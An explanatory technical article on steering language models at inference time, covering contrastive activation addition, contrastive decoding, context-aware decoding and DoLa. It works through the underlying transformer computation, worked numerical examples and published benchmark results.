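# Contrastive Activation Addition and Layer-Contrast Decoding as Ways to Steer Language Models

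## How a language model computes its next word, and where two computations can be compared

Contrastive activation addition and layer-contrast decoding change what a language model writes as it writes, without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Both methods subtract the result of one computation in the network from the result of another and use the difference to alter the next word.

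*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, CAA, that subtracts a model's internal state on examples of the opposite of a behaviour from its internal state on examples of that behaviour, then adds the difference while the model generates text. The behaviours included refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce factual errors by comparing the prediction at the end of the network with one taken from partway through. Both methods use subtraction, and following one word through the network helps show why this can be useful in either place.

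### From one token to the next

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table then turns each ID into a list of numbers called a vector. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the word "cat" might have the ID 1777 and a vector that starts with 0.41 and ends with 0.97. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each vector has 1,600 numbers.

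The vector now passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that version of GPT-2. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention mostly moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up something from "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately, and it often transforms features or retrieves facts, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

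h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the token's vector when it reaches layer l, and f is everything the layer computes, with different learned weights in every layer. The formula leaves out the other tokens, which f also uses through attention, and a rescaling step called layer normalisation. An activation is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running activation, which each layer reads and adds to, the residual stream.

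Applying the formula at every layer shows that the activation at the top of the network equals the original embedding plus the sum of all the updates. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. A vector that a researcher adds by hand persists in the same way.

After the last layer comes the output head, also known as the unembedding. It is a matrix W with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the final activation produces one raw score per token. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

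p = softmax(W h)

Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits 5 and 4, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. Logits of 105 and 104 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The last step is to choose the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

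### Early exit: a prediction from a middle layer

The activation has the same length at every layer, so one can apply the output head before the final layer, for example by computing softmax(W h(l)) at layer 12 or layer 33. This is called early exit, though researchers who use it to study models rather than to save time usually call it the logit lens, a name from nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. It gives the prediction the model would have made if all later updates to the running sum were zero.

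On GPT-2 the result mostly made sense, though this wasn't guaranteed. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave tokens of the right part of speech, and by the middle of the network the final layer's top choice was usually among the leading candidates. One test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, in which "model with 175" is followed by "billion". At that point some earlier layers ranked "million" first, and the final layer ranked a comma first. So the predictions move towards the model's final answer, which may differ from the real next word.

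Applying the output head to an intermediate layer works only if that layer's vectors use similar coordinates to the final layer's. A network could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. It would lose no information, but applying the output head before the last layer would give gibberish. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why real models do not end up like this. Each layer adds to its input instead of rewriting it, so it is easy to leave the vector in the same coordinates. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Chuang and colleagues also use residual connections, the "h(l) +" part of the formula, to explain why hidden representations change gradually and why early exit can work without special training.

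The middle layers are only partly readable, though. In one of the GPT-2 tests, the text repeated a phrase word for word, which made "plasma" the obvious next token, but the lens showed "plasma" only in the very last layers. The earlier layers must have carried the information in a form that the output head could not decode. The lens works much less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on its example text. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other openly available models, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token itself.

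They also found that early exit, averaged over a lot of text, gives some tokens far more probability than the final layer does. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias came to 4 or 5 bits on a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits on that measure. Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer and applies it before the output head. DoLa applies the head without this correction, so it inherits any errors that uncorrected early exit makes on a given model.

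### Where a difference can go

Suppose a model gives two candidate tokens, A and B, logits of 5 and 4, and a second computation, which might be an early exit from the same model or a different model, gives them 5 and 2. Token A leads in both. Subtracting the second set of logits from the first leaves 0 for A and 2 for B, so after softmax B has a probability of 88%. The subtraction favors the token whose first score most exceeds its second, which helps only if that difference tracks something desirable. Chuang and colleagues subtract log probabilities instead of logits, but the final probabilities are the same because the two differ only by a constant that softmax ignores.

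An intervention on the output scores happens after all the layers have run, so it leaves that token's activations unchanged and affects only which token is chosen. It can still change the rest of a paragraph, but only because the chosen token becomes part of the text that the model processes next.

The other place to compare two computations is the residual stream. Adding a vector to the activation at layer 13 changes the input to layer 14 and every layer after it, which in turn changes the logits. It also affects later tokens, because their attention draws on the altered activations of earlier ones. The intervention therefore affects much more of the computation than a subtraction on the output scores, whose effect on each token's probability can be calculated in advance. Its outcome is also harder to predict, because a vector added at layer 13 of a 32-layer model still has to pass through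 19 layers of nonlinear computation.

A contrast between output scores is recomputed for every token, because both computations run on the current text. CAA instead computes its difference in advance from a set of examples, then adds the same vector for every input.

### Contrast pairs, steering vectors and multipliers

The examples come in contrast pairs, each made of two inputs that are alike except that one shows a behaviour and the other shows its opposite. For example, Panickssery and colleagues used a question about whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as answer A and "no" as answer B. One input in the pair is the question followed by the letter A, and the other is the same question followed by the letter B.

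Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers. For one pair of inputs, the positive input gives the activation (3, 5) and the negative input gives (1, 4), so the difference is (2, 1). For another pair, the activations are (6, 2) and (4, 3), so the difference is (2, −1). The average of these differences, called the mean difference, is (2, 0). This is a steering vector, a vector added to activations during generation to change the model's behaviour.

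The second number went up in one pair and down in the other, so averaging cancelled the change, while the first number rose by 2 both times. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the general reason: variation unrelated to the behaviour has the same distribution on both sides, so with enough examples it cancels out of the difference between the means. But if the positive examples all happened to be more polite as well, politeness would end up in the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that other factors that occur together with the target concept in the data can contaminate the vector in this way.

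Using the vector in the toy model requires a multiplier, a signed number that sets the vector's strength and direction. Suppose a new input gives the activation (1, 4). For simplicity, assume that no more layers follow and that the two numbers are the logits for "yes" and "no".

| Multiplier | Activation after steering | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 4) | 0.7% |
| 0 | (1, 4) | 4.7% |
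| 1 | (3, 4) | 27% |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 73% |

Each step adds the same amount to the activation, but because of the softmax, the probability changes by 4 points, then 22, then 46. The same addition can therefore have a small effect on one input and a large effect on another. This makes the choice of multiplier very important, and the examples do not determine it. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) says that an extracted vector "gives a direction but not a strength", and chooses the strength by trying five values on 200 held-out instructions.

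The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, so moving an activation along one of these directions strengthens or weakens the matching concept. Activation steering relies on this being true of the target behaviour, at least closely enough for one fixed vector to work on many inputs.

Steering a behaviour assumes less than the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every concept has its own direction. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Still, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that a substantial fraction of the papers that use the term take the hypothesis as a premise to justify their tools. They argue that evidence for one concept, in one layer of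 one model, does not automatically apply to other concepts, layers or models.

### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The usual ways to change a model's behaviour are prompting, which changes the input text, and fine-tuning, which continues training and changes the model's weights. Steering changes neither the text nor the weights, so setting the multiplier to zero immediately restores the original model. Steering can also be combined with the other two methods, for example by adding a vector to a fine-tuned model that has been given a prompt.

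Adding a vector or reading a prediction from a middle layer requires access to the model's activations. Methods that compare the final predictions of two models or two prompts don't need activations, but they do need the full set of output scores. A service that returns only finished text provides neither. For this reason, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which tested steering methods on up to 36 models, used only open ones.

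The method usually requires no training, because computing a mean difference takes only ordinary runs of the model on the contrast pairs, plus some trial and error over layers and multipliers. But the extracted vectors can be much less effective than trained ones. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compared extracted vectors with vectors trained on 400 instructions, using the same method to add both kinds to the model. Across nine behaviours and 18 models, the trained vectors scored 0.68 and the best extracted ones 0.17, even though choosing the best extracted variant after seeing the results favoured extraction. This suggests that adding a vector can be a strong intervention, and that much of the weakness of extracted vectors comes from how researchers find them.

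### The recurring tests

Four sets of questions come up again and again in experiments on these methods.

- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt a model into false answers which people find plausible. In its multiple-choice form, MC1 is the share of questions on which the single correct answer gets the highest probability, MC2 is the share of probability that goes to the correct answers together, and MC3 measures how well the model ranks correct answers above wrong ones.
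- MMLU tests general knowledge and problem-solving with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Steering researchers mostly use it to check for damage to other abilities.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems in words, which a model solves by writing out its reasoning step by step.
- The behaviour questions of Perez and colleagues (2022) offer two answers, one that shows a trait or behaviour and one that shows its opposite, which makes them easy to turn into contrast pairs. Language models wrote many of them. Braun used 36 sets from this collection, while Panickssery and colleagues relied mainly on a companion set that people wrote, the source of the slang question.

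## Contrastive decoding: subtracting a weaker model's prediction, or a second prompt's

Contrastive decoding chooses each token by comparing the predictions of a strong language model and a weak one. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, introduced it for writing long passages, where the usual ways of choosing tokens have opposite faults: greedy decoding gets repetitive, and sampling drifts off topic. Small models have both faults to a greater degree than large ones, so subtracting a small model's prediction should remove some of them. The method looks for tokens with a high value of

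score = log p_strong(token) − log p_weak(token)

In one example, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the strong model gives a high probability to repeating either word. It gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but "1961" scores highest after the subtraction because the weak model gives it a far lower probability.

### Why the subtraction needs a cut-off

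The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and ignores how large they are. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the models give three of the possible next tokens these probabilities:

| Next token | Strong model | Weak model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| quartz | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |

"Quartz" makes no sense here, but it has by far the highest ratio and would win. Contrastive decoding prevents this with a plausibility cut-off, which keeps a token only if

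p_strong(token) ≥ α × (the highest p_strong of any token)

Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. The highest probability in the table is 0.60, so the method discards every token with a probability below 0.06, including "quartz", and selects "Canberra".

The same problem occurs with real models. In the "1961" example, the strong model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the weak model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times smaller, so "NetMessage" had the highest score. When Li and colleagues removed the cut-off, the text's score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

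The cut-off also prevents errors when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference is almost zero, and without the cut-off a bad token could score higher. The cut-off excludes every other token, because they share only 0.01 and none can reach a tenth of 0.99. With α at 0.1, the top token is the only candidate whenever its probability is above about 91%, so sampling becomes greedy decoding at that step. This side effect matters a great deal in the retests below.

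### The first results

Li and colleagues paired GPT-2 XL with the smallest GPT-2, and OPT-13B with OPT-125M, which has about a hundredth as many parameters. The models continued 32-word openings from news, Wikipedia and stories. Human raters compared contrastive decoding with nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from the most probable tokens. They preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Greedy decoding could not have matched this, because its text was extremely repetitive.

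The method also helped with mathematics. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version that keeps the strong model's own logits in the score:

score = (1 + β) logit_strong(token) − β logit_weak(token)

The strength β sets how much the difference counts, and β = 0 gives ordinary decoding. With LLaMA-65B as the strong model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the weak one, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 51.0% with ordinary decoding to 56.8% at β = 0.5, but fell to 44.6% at β = 1. Both methods used greedy decoding. The cut-off never removes the top token, so it cannot change a greedy choice by itself, and the gain must have come from the subtraction.

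The gains did not extend to every task. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy fell from 10.6% to 10.3%. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast amplifies what the strong model has learned better than the weak one, so it can't help with problems that are too hard for both. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.9%.

### A second prompt instead of a second model

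The weaker prediction can also come from the same model with a less useful prompt. (DoLa, the subject of the next section, takes it from an early layer.) Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, did this to make models rely on a passage in the prompt instead of what they had memorised. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the passage:

score = (1 + β) logit(token | passage, question) − β logit(token | question)

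Classifier-free guidance, which Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted from image generation, can subtract the prediction from any second prompt. A negative prompt is one that represents what the user wants to move away from:

score = log p(token | negative prompt) + γ [log p(token | prompt) − log p(token | negative prompt)]

If the negative prompt is the question alone and γ = 1 + β, the two formulas give the same probabilities. A weight γ of 0 gives the negative prompt's prediction, and a weight of 1 gives the ordinary one. A weight above 1 goes past the ordinary prediction, further away from the negative prompt's.

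An example from Shi and colleagues shows why this can help. They gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but when asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two". Suppose the logit of "Three" is 3 below that of "Two" without the document and 1 below with it. The document raises "Three" by 2 points relative to "Two", which isn't enough to change the answer. Setting γ = 2 doubles that shift, so "Three" ends up 1 point ahead (−3 + 2 × 2 = 1). If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "Three" rises from 27% with the document alone to 73%.

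In the original experiments, context-aware decoding helped most where the passage contradicted what the model had learned. On NQ-Swap, which replaces the true answer in each passage with another name, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The accuracy of the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which was tuned to follow instructions, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the unaltered passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attributed to the model having been trained on those questions.

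Sanchez and colleagues found that a weight of 1.5 raised LLaMA-7B from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. But its TriviaQA score fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, a loss of factual recall like the one O'Brien and Lewis saw. Too high a weight also hurt a small code-writing model, which solved 11.0% of programming tasks on its first attempt with no guidance, 11.8% at a weight of 1.1, and 8.6% at a weight of 2.

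They also tested negative prompts on a chatbot, GPT4All-J. The negative prompt was the chatbot's default instruction, which asks for "an appropriate response", and the main prompt changed one word to ask for a "sad" one, for example, so the two resemble a contrast pair. At a weight of 3, people judged that the guided answer followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and it was about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided answer. Relevance declined at weights of 4 and above. The study had only 611 votes across six weights, so the best weight is uncertain.

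In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built tests from instructions that developers give real chatbots. They report that classifier-free guidance can considerably improve how well models follow such instructions, though no technique they tried made models reliable.

### Context-aware decoding on newer models

*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) retested context-aware decoding on six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. The method raised scores by 7.8 points on passages that contradict what the model has memorised and lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages. At twice the chosen strength, the loss on ordinary passages grew to 7.7 points.

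The loss occurs because the subtraction favors tokens that are unlikely without the passage, and an answer the model already knows is likely even without it. Asked who plays Zooey in *I Love You, Man*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "Rashida Jones" from a passage that names both the actor and the character. With context-aware decoding, it answered "Zooey Rice", the character. This would also explain the drop that Shi and colleagues saw in FLAN-T5, since a model trained on the questions is especially likely to know the answers.

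Lee and colleagues found another problem. Removing the passage also means rewriting the instruction to use it, so the two prompts differ in more than one way. They therefore compared the full prompt with two others, one with an unrelated passage and one with the opposite instruction ("ignore the passage"), and gave each difference its own strength. This gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. Much of the harm therefore came from the choice of second prompt and the use of a single shared strength, and a better-designed contrast avoided it.

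### Do the gains in vision-language models come from the contrast?

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, often mention objects that are not in the picture. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model a second time on a noisy copy of the image and subtracts the second prediction from the first. The noise is meant to make the model guess from what such scenes usually contain. For the second run, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) instead adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative parts of the image. All three use the plausibility cut-off.

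Much of the evidence for them came from POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in an image, with "yes" correct half the time. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that VCD mostly made models answer "yes" more often. On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" too rarely, 39% of the time, and VCD raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, it already answered "yes" 54% of the time, and VCD lowered its accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%. Simply answering "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close beat VCD on the first set, with 89.6% accuracy.

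Those tests used greedy decoding. With sampling, the cut-off alone can affect the results. In one example, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The cut-off removes "yes" because its probability is less than a tenth of that of "no", so the model can no longer pick the wrong answer by chance. Yin and colleagues conclude that the cut-off explains nearly all of the gains under sampling, but their results support a weaker claim. Over nine comparisons on one dataset, the cut-off alone added an average of 1.4 points and VCD added 2.0.

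The case against VCD is stronger for image captions. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, measured the percentage of captions that mention at least one absent object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
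| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding, which needs no second run, did best on all three models. When Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's differences on LLaVA with random numbers of similar size, the error rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%, so the real differences worked less well than random ones.

The evidence is stronger for SID, which beat the cut-off alone on LLaVA, though not on the two newer models. *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), which introduced SID, had already tested the methods on LLaVA without the cut-off. Removing the cut-off raised VCD's error rate from 48.0% to 51.9%, slightly worse than the 51.3% for plain sampling, but raised SID's only from 45.0% to 46.5%.

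Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measured the effect of the subtraction before any cut-off is applied. They showed models 2,000 images, each with five candidate objects, and checked whether the subtraction favoured the objects present in the image over the others. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one correct answer. Its accuracy without any contrast was 71.1%. AvisC is another method that changes the image representation inside the model.

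| Method | Subtraction favours the right answer | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6% of questions | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD shifted answers in the wrong direction more often than not, and a higher strength made it worse. SID corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct ones wrong, which may be why it also did worse at the higher strength.

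The high scores of ICD and AvisC suggest that some contrasts carry useful information, but these accuracies were measured on sampled answers. If the second prediction is nearly flat, subtracting it only widens the gaps between the original logits. Sampling then picks the top answer more often, as greedy decoding always does, and this raises accuracy when the right answer was already ahead. A comparison with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain remains.

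### What a second prediction costs

Running the same model on a second prompt roughly doubles the computation, and Lee and colleagues' method, which uses three prompts, took 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling. One could instead use the extra computation to run a larger model. Sanchez and colleagues compared a model using guidance with a model twice its size and found no significant difference on five of nine tasks, while each did better on two of the other four.

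A separate weak model can require much less computation. O'Brien and Lewis estimate that their 1.5-billion-parameter model added 3.25% to the computation of LLaMA-65B. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that the extra computation can disappear if a system already uses speculative decoding. In that method, a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, so the small model's predictions are already available.

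Finding a suitable weak model is difficult. It needs the same vocabulary as the strong one, so that the scores refer to the same tokens, and it has to make the same kinds of mistakes more often. With LLaMA-65B as the strong model, a 1.5-billion-parameter weak model raised GSM8K accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter one lowered it. A model can also be too weak. When Li and colleagues used simple three-word statistics in place of a neural network, text quality dropped because the errors no longer matched the strong model's. For summarisation, where the small model's most likely outputs were already good, subtracting them made the summaries worse.

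## DoLa: subtracting an early layer's prediction from the final layer's

DoLa, short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers", takes its weaker prediction from an earlier layer of the same network instead of from a separate weak model. Both predictions therefore share a vocabulary and come from a single run of the model. Chuang and colleagues reasoned that early layers already capture which words would fit the sentence, while later layers add knowledge about the world. If so, a token whose probability rises in the later layers is more likely to be correct than one that was already probable in the early layers.

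The DoLa paper reported large gains on Meta's first LLaMA models in 2023, but Da Silva and colleagues later found far smaller gains on most other models.

### How DoLa chooses a token

The model processes the text as usual, and the calculation then has six steps.

1. Apply the output head to the last token's activation at several candidate layers, which gives one early-exit prediction per layer. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, the candidates are either the even-numbered layers from 0 to 14 or those from 16 to 30. Layer 0 is the token's embedding, before any layer has added to it.
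2. Measure how much each early prediction differs from the final layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
3. Select the candidate layer with the largest divergence. This is the premature layer.
4. Discard every token that has less than a tenth of the top token's probability at the final layer.
5. Give each remaining token the score log p_final(token) − log p_premature(token).
6. Lower the scores of tokens that the model has already used, then apply softmax to get probabilities.

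The whole calculation starts again for the next token, so the premature layer can change from one token to the next.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two predictions, p and q, with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

Each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if no token has nonzero probability under both. Chuang and colleagues choose the layer with the largest divergence because the prediction changed a lot after that layer, which makes it more likely that later layers added factual knowledge.

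Hugging Face, which hosts open models and software for running them, uses a slightly different measure in its implementation. The code averages Σ m log(m/p) and Σ m log(m/q), which swaps the roles of the average and the two predictions. The result is still 0 for identical predictions, but it has no upper limit, so the code could sometimes select a different layer.

Step 4 is the plausibility cut-off from contrastive decoding, with the same α of 0.1 as Li and colleagues used. DoLa has no strength setting like the β of some other contrastive methods, so a token with a final probability of 5% can pass the cut-off and beat one with 45% if its probability rose by a larger factor between the early layer and the final one.

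The penalty in step 6 comes from *CTRL* (2019). Keskar, McCann and colleagues divided the score of every token already generated by a constant and found that about 1.2 worked well. Software usually multiplies negative scores instead, since dividing would raise them. Chuang and colleagues added the penalty, also at 1.2, because DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences during long chains of reasoning. The penalty improved DoLa's results on two reasoning tests but made ordinary decoding worse.

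### An example with two candidate layers

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer and has a high probability at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", grows towards the end. Suppose the model gives these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

| Next token | Layer 16 | Layer 28 | Final layer |
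|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| All others together | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose "Seattle". DoLa first compares the layers. If all the other tokens are grouped as one, the divergence from the final layer is 0.20 for layer 16 and 0.02 for layer 28, so DoLa selects layer 16 as the premature layer. The cut-off is a tenth of 0.45, or 0.045, and we assume that none of the grouped tokens reaches it individually.

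The score of "Seattle" is log(0.45/0.40), or about 0.12, and the score of "Olympia" is log(0.40/0.05), or about 2.08. After softmax, "Olympia" has a probability of 88%. With layer 28 as the premature layer, "Olympia" would still rank first, but with a probability of only 57%, because most of its rise had already happened by that layer.

The result depends on the wrong answer being probable early, because the calculation doesn't check which answer is true. If layer 16 had given "Seattle" a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.40, "Seattle" would have risen by a larger factor than "Olympia" and ended up with 74%.

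### Do facts appear in the late layers?

The main evidence for the idea came from a test in which Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. As it answered, they measured the divergence between the final layer's prediction and that of every second earlier layer. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence was still large in the last few layers. For function words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, it was very small from the middle layers onwards.

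They then ran the model on about 3,250 examples of news text in which people had marked the names, and recorded which layer's prediction differed most from the final layer's for each token. That layer was 20 or later for 59% of the tokens in names, compared with 22% of other tokens. For 76% of the other tokens, it was layer 0.

So LLaMA-7B tends to settle its predictions for names later, but this doesn't show that the late changes make the predictions more accurate. Names are harder to predict than words like "the", which could by itself keep the predictions changing for longer. And a word can appear late in early-exit predictions even though the model had computed it earlier, as "plasma" did in GPT-2.

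The measurement is also somewhat noisy, because Chuang and colleagues sorted the tokens by the word that actually came next in the news text, which may differ from the model's prediction. The model might have predicted a name where the text had an ordinary word, or the reverse.

### Results on TruthfulQA

The largest reported gains were on the open-ended form of TruthfulQA, in which the model writes its own answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the test's 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model that always replied "No comment" would therefore score as perfectly truthful, so they also rate whether each answer is informative.

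Rating answers by hand is expensive, so Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to do it. Its truthfulness ratings matched human ratings 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training. Chuang and colleagues also used fine-tuned GPT-3 models to rate each answer for truthfulness and informativeness. Their main score combines the two ratings and is roughly the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative.

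The table shows their results, in percent. A refusal is the answer "I have no comment", which the prompt offers as an option.

| Model | Method | Truthful | Refusals | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Ordinary decoding | 30.4 | 2.9 | 26.9 |
| | DoLa | 42.1 | 0.6 | 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | Ordinary decoding | 38.8 | 6.7 | 32.4 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 55.3 | 20.3 | 44.4 |
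| | DoLa | 48.8 | 2.1 | 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | Ordinary decoding | 62.5 | 38.1 | 31.7 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 81.5 | 62.7 | 36.7 |
| | DoLa | 56.4 | 8.2 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | Ordinary decoding | 50.2 | 19.1 | 34.8 |
| | Contrastive decoding | 75.0 | 44.6 | 43.4 |
| | DoLa | 54.3 | 4.8 | 49.2 |

DoLa raised the combined score by 12 to 17 points on all four models. For example, LLaMA-33B was asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. It generated July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and the correct date, August 2, 1776, with DoLa.

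The gain has different causes at different model sizes. On LLaMA-7B, refusals were rare with or without DoLa, so nearly all of the gain came from more truthful answers. On LLaMA-33B, refusals fell from 38.1% to 8.2%, and the percentage of truthful answers also fell. If every refusal was counted as truthful, the model's other answers were truthful 39% of the time with ordinary decoding and 53% with DoLa. But because the model answered many more questions with DoLa, false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6% of the total.

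One of the questions is about the effects of red shoes. With ordinary decoding, LLaMA-33B generated "I have no comment", which the judge scored as truthful but uninformative. With DoLa, it generated an answer saying that red shoes make it harder to hide because people notice them easily, which the judge scored as informative but false. Whether a change like this is worthwhile depends on the use. In a medical setting, a refusal may be much better than a false answer, but the combined score gives both zero.

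### Compared with contrastive decoding and inference-time intervention

Contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the weak model, made the models more truthful than DoLa did, but mainly because they refused to answer more often. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the larger models were better at following the prompt, which mentions "I have no comment" as a possible reply. That would make the reply much more probable under the strong model than under the weak one, so the subtraction would favour it.

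The other comparison was with *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which adds vectors inside the model. Li, Patel and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each attention head, one of the units that operate side by side in an attention layer. Each classifier used only that head's activations to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average activation on false answers from the average on true ones, and added a multiple of that difference while the model wrote. This is a steering vector made from a mean difference, applied at selected heads instead of to the whole residual stream.

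On LLaMA-7B, inference-time intervention scored 43.5 on the combined measure and DoLa scored 40.8. However, the 43.5 comes from the original inference-time intervention experiment, in which the unmodified model scored 30.5, compared with 26.9 in the DoLa experiment. The gains were therefore 13.0 and 13.9 points, too close to say that either method was better.

DoLa needs much less labelled data than inference-time intervention, which used labelled answers to 5% of the questions to find its vectors. DoLa used labels only to choose between two ranges of layers. A simpler use of the same 5%, putting the questions and truthful answers in the prompt as examples, raised the score to 49.5, higher than either method alone. Adding inference-time intervention to that prompt raised it to 51.4.

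### Reasoning and longer answers

Chuang and colleagues also tested whether DoLa helps on questions that require reasoning. They measured the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and StrategyQA. Each StrategyQA item is a yes/no question that takes several facts to answer, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
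| LLaMA-7B | StrategyQA | 60.1 | – | 64.1 |
| | GSM8K | 10.8 | – | 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | StrategyQA | 66.6 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| | GSM8K | 16.7 | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | StrategyQA | 69.9 | 66.7 | 72.1 |
| | GSM8K | 33.8 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | StrategyQA | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.9 |
| | GSM8K | 51.2 | 44.0 | 54.0 |

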